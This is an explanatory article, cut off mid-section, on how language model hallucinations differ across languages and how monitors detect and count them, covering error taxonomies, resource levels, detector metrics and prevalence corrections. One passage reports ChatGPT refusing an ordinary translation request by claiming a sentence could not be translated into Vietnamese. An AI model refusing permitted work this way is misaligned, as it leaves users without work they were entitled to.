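# How language model hallucinations differ across languages and how to monitor them

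## What hallucinations, terminology errors and language resource levels are

A language model hallucinates when it writes fluent text that is false about the world or that its source text does not support. Models do this in every language they can write, but how often they do it, what kind of errors they make and how likely someone is to notice can all change with the language. For example, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for the capital of Irion County in west Texas. The model correctly answered Mertzon, the county seat, in English and German, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali, and its Urdu answer was also wrong.

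Albemarle and Harbor Beach are real American place names, so a reader who does not know Texas has little reason to doubt either. The model had evidently learned the right answer, since it gave it twice, but it is less clear why it failed on the other three questions. The county's name may be part of the reason. Texans pronounce it "EYE-ree-un". The Bengali question spells it roughly by that sound and the Hindi question roughly by its English letters, and the model had to recognise an obscure county from both spellings. One question is not enough to draw conclusions about a language, and a newer model may well answer Mertzon in all five.

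### Factual, faithfulness and terminology errors

The Hindi answer is a *factual error*, a hallucination that contradicts facts about the world. To catch it, a checker needs a source outside the conversation, such as a list of county seats.

A *faithfulness error* is a hallucination judged against a supplied text, such as the article behind a summary or the source of a translation. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article stating that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary stating that the FDA rejected it. A reader can see the mistake by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about vaccines. *HAD* (2025), which sets out its own taxonomy for training detectors, also defines this class without reference to outside facts.

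*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) uses the same two branches in its definition, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls them "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucination. Usage is not settled, though, and several overlapping schemes exist.

The two tests can disagree about the same sentence. Sherwood was the seat of Irion County until 1939. Suppose a model translates a 1935 county guide that names Sherwood as the seat into Hindi. If the translation keeps Sherwood, it is faithful to the source but false as a statement about the county today. Changing the name to Mertzon, the current seat, would make the statement true but would be a faithfulness error. A publisher of historical documents wants Sherwood and a travel information service probably wants Mertzon, so whoever builds a check has to decide beforehand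 which standard applies. An error rate that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

A model makes a *terminology error* when it renders a specialised term with a word that the field or the client does not use for it, or renders the term inconsistently. For example, a software company's German manuals might always call a folder *Ordner*, while a model translates "folder" as *Verzeichnis*, which is good German for a directory. Most readers would still follow the instruction correctly, but the word is wrong for this client, and if *Ordner* appears two lines later, the reader may start looking for two different things. Other terminology errors change the meaning. In an English contract, "consideration" is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Translating it into German as *Überlegung*, the act of thinking something over, is both a terminology error and unfaithful to the source.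 To catch either mistake, the checker needs a list of approved terms for that field in that language, because checking against an encyclopedia will not reveal them.

### Resource level

Each of these checks depends on material that may not exist in the language concerned. A language's *resource level* usually means how much text and labelled data (examples that people have marked with the right answer) it has. The most valuable labelled data for a hallucination check are *in-language labels*, which are model outputs in that language that someone has marked as correct or hallucinated.

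*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi et al., 2020) introduced a widely used scale that sorts languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. Labelled data is measured by the number of datasets in two large research catalogues, and unlabelled text is estimated from the number of Wikipedia pages. Class 5, the richest, has seven languages, including English and German. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, about 88% of those sorted, with a billion speakers in total. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class. In one comparison from the paper, a national language with 29 million native speakers has about 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogue entries, while another with 18 million has 5,500 articles and two entries.

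Bengali falls in class 3, for languages with a fair amount of raw text online and too little labelled data. In *Structural Silence*, Roy and Roy (2026) estimate that Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers but accounts for less than 0.5% of web content. This is compatible with the class 3 label because the amount of Bengali text is fair in absolute terms, though very small for a language with so many speakers. Bengali text is also scarce in training data, which is measured in *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that models read. Roy and Roy compare about 30 billion Bengali tokens in Sangraha, a large collection of text in Indian languages, with about 2 trillion English tokens in another collection, Common Corpus. They offer the resulting ratio of 67 to 1 only as an order of magnitude, since the collections are separate projects.

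Even that ratio makes Bengali look somewhat better resourced than it is, because common tokenizers split its script into smaller pieces. In Roy and Roy's example, the phrase "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali. A billion Bengali tokens therefore contain less content than a billion English ones.

How far a language lags in resources depends a good deal on what you count. The table below lists Wikipedia's article counts from late 2026 alongside two estimates of web share from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet.

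| Language | Wikipedia articles | Share of all web pages | Share of pages, million most visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,000 | 20.08% | 21.77% |
| German | 3,170,000 | 2.15% | 6.93% |
| Urdu | 727,000 | 0.83% | 0.20% |
| Bengali | 191,000 | 1.48% | 0.33% |
| Hindi | 173,000 | 3.77% | 0.75% |

Urdu has nearly four times as many Wikipedia articles as Bengali but little more than half as many web pages. Hindi is ahead of German on the web as a whole but far behind it on the most visited sites. Counting websites instead of pages also changes the figures. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% and German at 5.9%, while the same firm's *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026) puts Bengali below 0.1%, at most a fifteenth of OBDILCI's figure. None of these counts measures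 quality. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) treats poor and unrepresentative data as a separate limitation from scarcity.

Researchers use "low-resource" loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers on such languages, found no agreed definition. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data (39.8%), while a lack of online text was much less common (6.9%).

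Some object to calling languages of this size low-resource. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) notes that researchers have applied the label to Bengali, Japanese and Dutch, and argues that when a language has millions of speakers, the data is there for anyone willing to collect it. This seems right about what is possible, and it matters for budgets, because a company can hire Bengali speakers to label model outputs but may find nobody for a language with a few hundred speakers. But a check that has to run next month can use only the labels that exist by then, and in that sense Bengali is low-resource today.

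*A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2020) gives the most useful breakdown for practical purposes. It separates three things a language may lack: labels for the task, unlabelled text, and auxiliary data such as labels in another language or a translation system. A team with no Bengali labels might still have English ones and a tool to translate them. It might also try *cross-lingual transfer*, which is using a detector on a language for which it had no labels. The survey warns that a method that works with one set of auxiliary resources may fail without them.

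### What a monitor does and how to score it

A *monitor* is the whole system that checks a model's outputs. Its main part is a *detector*, which gives each output a label or a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the likelihood of a hallucination. Some detectors also mark the *error span*, the exact stretch of words that is wrong. For translations, a *quality estimation* (QE) system can serve as the detector. It predicts a translation's quality from the source text and the translation itself, without a human reference translation. A monitor may also check terms against an approved list. It flags any output that scores above a set *threshold*, and usually a person then reads the flagged outputs and decides what to do with them.

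Measuring how well this works requires a *test set*, a collection of outputs whose correct labels are already known. The table below gives invented counts for one detector on 1,000 answers in each of two languages. The model hallucinates in 100 of the answers in language A and in 400 of those in language B.

| | Hallucinated, flagged | Hallucinated, missed | Correct, flagged | Correct, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
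| Language A | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| Language B | 320 | 80 | 30 | 570 |

*Recall* is the share of real errors that the monitor flags. In A it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real errors: the monitor flags 80 + 45 = 125 answers in A, of which 80 are hallucinations, so precision is 64%. *F1* combines the two in one number that is high only when both are high:

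F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For A this gives 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44, or about 0.71. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a monitor that never flagged anything would still classify 900 of the 1,000 answers in A correctly, compared with 935 for this monitor.

In B, the detector again catches 80% of the hallucinations and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct answers. But precision rises to 91% (320 out of 350) and F1 to 0.85, because there are more hallucinations to find. A reviewer in A spends more than a third of the working day on false alarms, and a reviewer in B less than a tenth. However, the detector misses 80 hallucinations in B, compared with 20 in A. Precision and F1 therefore cannot be compared directly between two languages without also knowing how often the model hallucinates in each.

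Results also depend on whether hallucinations are counted by token or by answer. Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš compute F1 over tokens, so a wrong name in a long answer is only a few tokens among hundreds. Counting by answer would mark the whole answer as hallucinated because of that name.

Unlike these figures, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the threshold is set. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random hallucinated output above a random correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance performance is 0.5. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a hallucinated and a correct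 answer, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Many papers multiply AUROC by 100 and would report 83.

AUROC does not measure whether a particular threshold will work. With a threshold of 0.55, the monitor in this example catches both hallucinations and raises one false alarm. Suppose the same detector scores every answer 0.2 lower in a second language. The order of the answers is unchanged and AUROC is still 0.83, but the hallucination that scored 0.6 now scores 0.4, so the monitor misses it.

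Anyone who runs a model in thirty languages has to decide how much of the monitoring system to build separately for each one. A *shared detector*, one that serves every language, saves a great deal of labelling and upkeep, provided that what it learned from some languages holds in the rest. Sharing a threshold also requires a score of 0.55 to mean the same thing in every language. A shared test set, in practice often an English one and its translations, relies on translated questions producing the same errors as the questions people really ask in each language. The two spellings of Irion County are some reason to doubt that they do. Any part that cannot be shared will need in-language labels, if only to test it, and low-resource languages are the most likely to lack them.

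## Sorting errors into types that can be compared across languages

A multilingual monitor is easier to plan when its builders know which kinds of error to expect in each language. A language identification program can catch a translation that came out in Spanish instead of Portuguese, without any hallucination labels. Catching a wrong county seat in a Hindi answer takes more work because someone has to look it up. If one language's errors were mostly wrong names and another's were mostly invented events, the two languages would need different checks. To find out whether errors differ in this way, researchers need a list of error types that annotators apply the same way in every language. They more or less have one for translation, but the types are much harder to tell apart in free answers, which a model writes without a source text to follow.

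### Six types for free answers

Ul Islam and colleagues sorted errors in answers to knowledge questions into six types from FAVA, an English dataset. Their multilingual version is MFAVA. The definitions and examples below come from their instructions to annotators.

| Type | What the annotator looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A wrong name, place or number that a swap would put right | "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" |
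| Relation | A wrong link between two things | "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama" |
| Invented | A thing or event that does not exist | "The annual conference of dragons" |
| Contradictory | A statement that completely contradicts the evidence | "The sun rises in the west" |
| Unverifiable | A factual statement that the reference neither confirms nor rules out | An undiscovered Van Gogh in the speaker's basement |
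| Subjective | An opinion | "Chocolate is the best flavor" |

The Hindi answer "Albemarle" to the question about Irion County is an entity error, because replacing that one word with "Mertzon" makes the answer true. But replacing "west" with "east" also corrects the sentence about the sun, and the sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin contradicts the evidence as completely as the one about the sun. The instructions give no order of precedence, so one annotator can label either sentence an entity error and another can label it a contradiction without either making a mistake.

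Asking questions in a fixed order would help annotators classify errors consistently. An annotator could ask first whether the statement is an opinion, then whether the reference can confirm or refute it, then whether the thing it describes exists, then whether swapping one name or number would correct it, and finally whether changing the relation would. Any remaining error is labeled contradictory. A different order would work as well, as long as annotators in every language use the same one.

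Subjective and unverifiable statements are not necessarily false, so a team counting false statements should leave them out. They make up about a third of the spans that people marked in MFAVA (1,868 of 5,777). Whether a statement is unverifiable also depends on the reference. MFAVA's annotators all worked from English Wikipedia articles. A monitor that checked Bengali answers against the much smaller Bengali Wikipedia would probably label more statements unverifiable than one that checked the same answers against the English edition.

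### How MFAVA's labels came about

Ul Islam and colleagues started from 300 questions, half from FAVA and half from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. For each question, GPT-4 wrote an answer of three to five sentences in the target language, based on a reference passage. The researchers then prompted it to insert errors of each type and tag them. They did this in 30 languages, at about $77 each. They had hoped to cover all 14 language families on their list, but found that even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote badly in languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil. The dataset therefore leaves out several of the languages for which people building a monitor have the least information.

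Human annotators also labelled the answers in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, without seeing GPT-4's tags. In each language, five annotators labelled the same 50 answers, and each then labelled another 50 alone. To qualify, they had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4's tags on ten samples. For the 50 shared answers, the researchers kept the labels of the annotator who agreed most with GPT-4. Both the qualifying test and this selection bias the human labels towards GPT-4's.

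The table below turns the human-labelled counts into shares of all marked spans in each language.

| | German | Russian | Arabic | Chinese | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 31% | 17% | 22% | 22% | 15% |
| Relation | 1% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Invented | 18% | 17% | 26% | 21% | 28% |
| Contradictory | 18% | 26% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| Unverifiable | 19% | 19% | 22% | 22% | 16% |
| Subjective | 13% | 14% | 10% | 11% | 15% |
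| Spans marked | 1,777 | 1,088 | 667 | 1,227 | 1,018 |

Entity errors make up 546 of the 1,777 German spans (31%) but only 184 of the 1,088 Russian ones (17%), while contradictory errors make up a larger share in Russian. Together, entity, relation and contradictory errors, the three types where the evidence shows a statement to be wrong, account for 50% of the German spans and 49% of the Russian ones. The gap in entity errors may therefore come mainly from differences in how the five German and five Russian annotators separated overlapping types. Across all five languages, entity errors alone range from 15% to 31% of spans, while the three types together range only from 41% to 50%.

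Some differences remain after the merging, such as the larger share of invented material in Turkish. These are still hard to interpret because GPT-4 inserted the errors on request, so the shares partly reflect how it carried out each instruction in each language. The totals are also hard to interpret. German annotators marked about 5.9 spans per answer and Arabic annotators about 2.2, but it is unclear how much of that gap comes from GPT-4 inserting fewer errors in Arabic and how much from annotators noticing fewer.

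### Whether people and classifiers can tell the types apart

GPT-4 and human annotators used the relation error label at very different rates. GPT-4's own tags mark 9,036 relation errors across the 30 languages, or 22% of all inserted errors. In the five languages that people labelled, they marked 145, or 2.5%. The two figures cover different sets of languages, but the wording of GPT-4's prompt seems a better explanation for most of the gap. The prompt describes relation errors as often involving verbs and often stating the opposite of the truth, and one of its examples leaves a blank for the verb between the FDA and Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. If GPT-4 wrote that the FDA "rejected" the vaccine, an annotator would have good reason to mark the statement as contradictory. People used that label for 22% of the spans they marked, compared with 10% in GPT-4's tags.

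In all five languages, annotators agreed less about the type of an error than about which words were wrong. On average they agreed more with GPT-4 than with one another, but the way the researchers had selected the annotators makes this less reassuring.

Classifiers were also worse at naming the type of an error than at finding it. Ul Islam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on machine-translated FAVA data in all 30 languages. Measured against human labels, its F1 for finding the wrong tokens and naming their type ranged from 30 in Chinese to 52 in Turkish. Its F1 for only finding them ranged from 59 to 73. They judged the scores for types too low to estimate how often each type occurs, so they reported only overall rates. This seems right, because a classifier that errs this often, and by different amounts in different languages, could show a difference between two languages where none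 exists.

Other datasets do not fill the gap. *Halluverse-M^3*, a 2026 benchmark in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, has only three types (entity, relation and whole-sentence errors). A language model inserted these errors too, and the researchers assigned the types at random to balance them, so the share of each type reflects the benchmark's design. Annotators' agreement on hallucination labels also varied substantially across four languages in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text. Agreement was consistently lower in French and highest in Chinese.

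### Four types for translations

Translation errors are easier to sort because the source text sets a clear standard. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) defined hallucinations by their *detachment* from the source. It separated fully detached translations, which have nothing to do with the source, from strongly detached ones, which keep some of it. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ChatGPT, which was translating into Croatian a sentence about Italian as an everyday language and Latin as a language of religious ceremonies, with a stray "or" added at the start. ChatGPT wrote about mysterious figures hiding behind the Spartacist Alliance.

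A *repetition loop* is easier to spot. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a correct Chinese translation of a hotel description ends with one character, part of the word for "trade", repeated over and over. The paper also gives an example of output in the *wrong language*. A model asked to translate "me: tbh i liked you blah blah blah" into Chinese only tidied up the English.

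*HalOmi*, by Dale, Voita and colleagues, defines an *omission* as leaving out part of the source. Suppose a medicine leaflet says "Take with food. Do not drive." and the German translation has only the first sentence. The source supports everything in the German, so strictly speaking this is not a hallucination and should be counted separately, but a monitor still has to look for it. *M^2PO* (2025), a paper on training translation models, treats hallucination and omission as the two main ways language models translate unfaithfully, and notes that fluent writing often hides both.

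Two of these checks are fairly easy to extend to new languages. Detecting output in the wrong language requires a language identifier. To detect loops, Guerreiro and colleagues counted how often the most frequent four-word sequence appeared in the translation and did the same for the source, then flagged the translation if its count was higher by at least two. They applied this check only to translations that also scored badly for quality, which keeps it from flagging text that is meant to repeat, such as a song lyric. Detecting detachment and omission requires comparing the meaning of two texts, and the tools for that work better in some languages than in others.

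### Translation errors by language, from 2023 to 2026

Guerreiro and colleagues carried out the broadest early comparison. They studied three dedicated translation models from the M2M-100 family, ranging from 418 million to 12 billion parameters, and SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest of them. The main test covered translation between English and 32 other languages in both directions, with 2,009 Wikipedia sentences for each. To find output detached from the source, they used a tool that measures how much each translation draws on the source, which requires access to the model's internal workings.

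Each of the three M2M models hallucinated in more than 11% of translations on average across low-resource directions, and in at most 0.03% across high-resource ones. A few very bad directions raised the low-resource averages considerably, since the medians were below 3%. Detached output was more common in low-resource directions, while loops were the most common type elsewhere. More than 90% of the hallucinations in the wrong language occurred when translating out of English. In Tamil, more than one hallucination in eight contained toxic text. Some of the toxic hallucinations exactly matched text in the web data used to build the models' training set.

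These differences also depend on the model. In low-resource directions, SMaLL100 had an average hallucination rate of 2.4%, compared with 11.2% for its 12-billion-parameter teacher model. SMaLL100 was trained on equal amounts of text for each language pair, and its design gave more weight to the encoder, which processes the source text.

ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 version) failed differently from the other models. The researchers had no access to its internals, so they left it out of the main test, but they did compare it with the others on sentences with small added errors such as misspellings. It produced no character loops there. When it failed, it often wrote in the wrong language, added extra text or refused to translate. In one case, it replied in Vietnamese that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. It also hallucinated more often in medium-resource languages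 (0.18%) than in low-resource ones (0.06%), the reverse of the usual pattern, although both rates are tiny. The researchers also tried it as a backup for unaltered sentences on which another model had hallucinated, and it consistently improved the translations in low-resource languages.

Researchers have since had to revise their vocabulary. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) uses the broader term "overgeneration" for the various kinds of extra text that language models produce. Wu and colleagues at Alibaba and Tianjin University found that leading models had hallucination rates at or near 0% on test sets built from older translation systems, so they built a harder test set with two main classes of error. *Instruction detachment* covers untranslated text and the wrong language, and *source detachment* covers additions and repetition. In their example of an addition, "So I got a Sky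 Q Mini Box for upstairs" becomes a Chinese sentence in which the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. The scheme has no class for omissions.

Wu and colleagues drew 370,000 English sentences for each of 11 target languages and had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Qwen3-Max translate them. Three judge models then voted on the roughly 16 million translations, and professional linguists sorted the ones that at least two judges had flagged. This left 5,435 hallucinations, or about one for every 3,000 translations. Portuguese had 1,025, Japanese 784 and Vietnamese 698, but Chinese had only 51. The researchers class all 11 languages as high-resource, so a simple lack of data cannot explain the twentyfold gap between Portuguese and Chinese.

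There are other reasons to be careful with that gap. The researchers sampled the English sentences separately for each language, so the models were not translating the same material. The rate also varied with length, and was highest (0.24%) for texts under 50 characters and lowest for those of 100 to 499. Some labels also look doubtful. In the paper's example of a wrong-language error, a model asked to translate "Small arms", followed by two dates, into Japanese wrote 小型武器 and the dates, which the annotators labeled as Chinese. But 小型武器 is also the normal Japanese term for small arms, and Japanese writes the dates with the same characters. If many short items are like this one, the Japanese count is too high.

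The clearest pattern was that the models often wrote Spanish when the target was Portuguese, and Chinese when it was Japanese. They confused Korean, which has its own script, with Chinese much less. All four models showed these tendencies, to different degrees. A short text can be valid in both languages of such a pair, so a monitor's language identifier will be least reliable on the pairs that models confuse most.

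The mix of types, however, depended heavily on the model. Additions made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations, while wrong-language errors made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's and 67% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's. Wu and colleagues break down all four types by model but only the wrong-language errors by target language. The languages most affected differed even between related models. DeepSeek-V3 had particular trouble with Arabic, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which was further trained in step-by-step reasoning, had a wrong-language failure rate of 87.9% in Vietnamese on this deliberately difficult test set. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and a team should expect a different mix whenever it changes models.

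Detached output still occurs. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English by several language models. Hallucinations were prevalent in translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages with very little data, and in many cases the models hallucinated everything in a set of medical conversations. Some output was random, some was on topic but unrelated to the sentence, and some added material to a real translation. Religious themes were common. This fits the low-resource pattern of 2023, but the paper describes its analysis as preliminary and gives no counts by type.

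### Why the mix of types could differ

The simplest explanation for an error is that the model never learned the fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tested this by counting how often facts appeared in the training text of OLMo-7B, an open model trained mainly on English. Within each language, the model was more likely to recall facts that had appeared more often. In Russian, it recalled almost all the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times. The study measured only recall, so it doesn't show whether a model that lacks a fact guesses a name, invents something or stays vague.

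Models often answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, so lack of knowledge cannot explain every error. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern using 10,000 facts about countries, tested in 13 languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal processing of two open models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, to find where the correct answer is lost. It used 2,619 facts, each written in 17 languages, and tested LLaMA2 in the 12 of those languages it supports and BLOOM in the 7 it supports.

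A model of this kind passes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers converted its internal state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" in English in its later middle layers but wrote "Toronto" in Chinese. Typically, the right answer rose in the ranking in the middle layers, both in English and in the language of the question, but a wrong answer overtook it in the last few layers, where the model switches to the output language.

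To test whether those last layers caused the errors, Wang and colleagues replaced them with a simple linear function fitted on answers the model had got right. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This is better evidence than the rankings alone, because changing the layers changed the answers. But the net gain corresponds to only about one in six or seven of the wrong answers. The layer-by-layer comparison also used questions that the models answered correctly in English, which excludes facts they had never learned, so it does not show which cause is more common. Both models are also small and old, and a current one may not fail at the same point.

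Names are a third possible cause, as the two spellings of Irion County suggest. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on the same 2,619 facts. They also asked the models to translate the names in each fact. For every pair of languages, they compared how well a model translated the names with how consistently it gave the right answer in both. The correlation was above 0.7 for the name in the question and above 0.5 for the name in the answer.

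Part of that correlation may come from the scoring. Both tests required the expected string, so a valid alternative spelling of a transliterated name would fail both. When Liu and colleagues added the English name to prompts in other languages, accuracy and consistency both improved substantially. For the Bengali question, this would mean writing "Irion County" in Latin letters. The result supports the explanation, although an English name might also help by steering the model towards what it learned from English text.

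Finally, splitting words into many rare tokens, as common tokenizers do with Bengali, might make them harder for a model to read or spell. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy for 10 models, including Llama 3.1 405B, in five subjects. More tokens per word went with lower accuracy in all 50 combinations of model and subject, and the relationship was statistically significant in 24. Twelve were still significant after correction for multiple tests, and in those, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. But languages with little training text also get split into more tokens, as the paper points out, so the results do not separate the effect of splitting from the effect of scarce training text.

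Each explanation suggests a different mix of errors. Trouble with the output language should produce near misses such as Toronto, a misread name could produce a whole answer about the wrong place, and rare tokens might lead to misspellings. These are guesses, because none of the experiments sorted errors into types. Sorting the errors on the 2,619 facts would hardly have shown a difference. The correct answers are capitals, continents, religions and the like, so almost any wrong answer is an entity error whatever caused it.

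### Errors that models make unprompted

There is fairly good evidence that error types differ by language in dedicated translation models. Guerreiro and colleagues found detached output concentrated in low-resource directions across their 64 pairings with English, and again in 25 directions that did not involve English, though their counts come from automatic detectors rather than human labels. For language models, the evidence supports a narrower claim. When a translation comes out in the wrong language, the target language strongly affects which one it is. The evidence does not show how the full mix of translation errors changes between languages when everything else is equal.

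The claim is unproven for free answers. The human-labelled counts in MFAVA describe errors that GPT-4 inserted, and the annotators who sorted them often disagreed about the type. A proper test would put the same questions to one model in each language and have several people label every answer, using a fixed order of precedence for overlapping types. Researchers would need to report agreement separately for each type, since people may agree well on opinions and badly on relations. Such a study would be expensive, as ul Islam and colleagues paid $4,581 for five languages with mostly one annotator per answer. Until then, a team can reasonably use types to diagnose errors in a single language, but it has no good grounds for checking names more often in German than in Russian.

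## Estimating how often a model hallucinates in each language

To count hallucinations, a detector only has to flag words, not name the kind of error. But if it misses half the hallucinations in one language and a quarter in another, the first language will look better than it is. Ul Islam and colleagues corrected for such detector errors in each of 30 languages and found no link between a language's resource level and how often models hallucinate in it. Other studies have found clearly higher rates in languages with less data.

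### From flagged tokens to a rate

Ul Islam and colleagues randomly sampled articles from each language's Wikipedia, keeping only those that had at least 2,000 characters and that several people had edited. They used GPT-4 to write one or two questions about each article, 51,133 in total, and had 11 open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters answer them. They then ran their detector, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, on each answer together with the article to flag tokens as hallucinated.

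The last step corrects the count, using the detector's precision and recall in that language as measured on MFAVA:

rate = (precision × detected tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Multiplying by precision takes out the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the hallucinations that the detector missed.

Correcting for the detector's precision and recall can reverse the ranking of two languages. Suppose the detector flags 8% of tokens in language A, where its precision is 0.60 and its recall is 0.75. The estimated hallucination rate is then 0.60 × 8% / 0.75, or 6.4%. In language B, the detector flags 7% of tokens, but its precision is 0.55 and its recall is 0.50, so the estimated rate is 0.55 × 7% / 0.50, or 7.7%.

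The more labelled errors the recall figures are based on, the more that reversal can be trusted. Suppose B's recall comes from 50 hallucinated spans of similar length, of which the detector found 25. The 95% confidence interval for recall is then about 0.36 to 0.64, which puts the estimated hallucination rate between 6.0% and 10.7%. A's 6.4% falls inside that range, so 50 labelled errors are too few to tell which language has the higher rate. The range accounts only for uncertainty in B's recall, but B's precision and both of A's figures are also estimates.

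### Whether precision carries over from the test set

The formula assumes the detector is as precise on real answers as it was on the test set. This is generally false, because the same detector is less precise where errors are rarer. In a medical example from StatsDirect's *Screening Test Errors*, a help page for statistical software, a test's precision falls from 99% when half the people tested are ill to 47% when one in 100 is.

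MFAVA probably has this problem. GPT-4 inserted the dataset's errors on purpose, so hallucinated tokens are likely to be more common there than in ordinary answers. If so, the detector's precision is lower on ordinary answers than on the test set, and the formula overstates the hallucination rate.

The standard alternative replaces precision with the *false alarm rate*, the share of correct tokens that the detector flags. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, described the correction for medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' outputs. The flagged tokens are the hallucinations that the detector caught plus its false alarms:

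flagged share = recall × rate + false alarm rate × (1 − rate)

Solving for the rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Recall and the false alarm rate do not change just because errors become rarer, so both are more likely to hold for real answers.

To apply this to languages A and B, suppose 10% of the tokens in each test set are hallucinated. Out of 1,000 test tokens in A, 100 are hallucinated and the detector catches 75. A precision of 0.60 means it flags 125 tokens, so it wrongly flags 50 of the 900 correct tokens, a false alarm rate of 5.56%. The corrected estimate for A is (8 − 5.56) / (75 − 5.56), or 3.5%. The same steps give B a false alarm rate of 4.55% and an estimate of 5.4%.

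B still has the higher rate, but both rates are well below the earlier estimates of 6.4% and 7.7%. On A's real answers, the detector's precision would be about 0.33 instead of 0.60. The two formulas agree only when hallucinated tokens are as common in the test set as in the answers being measured.

Even the ranking of A and B depends on the share of hallucinated tokens in the test sets. If 12% of B's test tokens were hallucinated instead of 10%, with the same precision and recall, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for B would be 3.2%, slightly below A's. Anyone who publishes a multilingual detector's precision and recall should therefore also publish either the false alarm rate for each test set or the share of hallucinated tokens in it, so that readers can calculate the false alarm rate themselves.

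The correction matters most when errors are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of scientific papers and uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers made the same criticism. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 87.1% and a false alarm rate of 3.2%. With these rates, the formula lowers a raw share of 5% to 2.1% but leaves one of 20% at 20%. Many published hallucination rates are closer to 5% than to 20%.

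The correction also breaks down when the detector is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when recall is only slightly above the false alarm rate, because the formula divides by the small difference between them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a weak detector, a model that checks automated transaction agents' conversations with a recall of roughly 0.2. When a detector like this reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, and when it reports none, the true rate could be anything. The paper also warns against mixing units. For hallucinations, this means that recall measured over whole answers cannot be used to correct a count of tokens.

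Recall and the false alarm rate may not carry over either. A detector might catch errors that GPT-4 inserted on request more easily than the errors a small model makes unprompted. A team that can pay for in-language labels can avoid the problem by having people label a random sample of the model's own answers, and then using the detector only to refine the result. One method for this, PPI++, starts from the rate that people found in the sample and adjusts it:

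rate = labelled rate + λ × (flagged share of all answers − flagged share of the sample)

Suppose people find a hallucination in 12% of 200 labelled answers, and the detector flags 15% of those 200 but only 13% of all the answers. The sample seems to contain slightly more hallucinations than the full set, so setting λ to 1 lowers the estimate to 10%. A λ closer to 0 gives the detector less weight, which makes sense if the detector is poor. The drawback is that each new model needs new labels in every language. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one Rogan–Gladen calibration can in principle be used for several models, if the detector has the same error rates on all of them.

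### Rates in 30 languages

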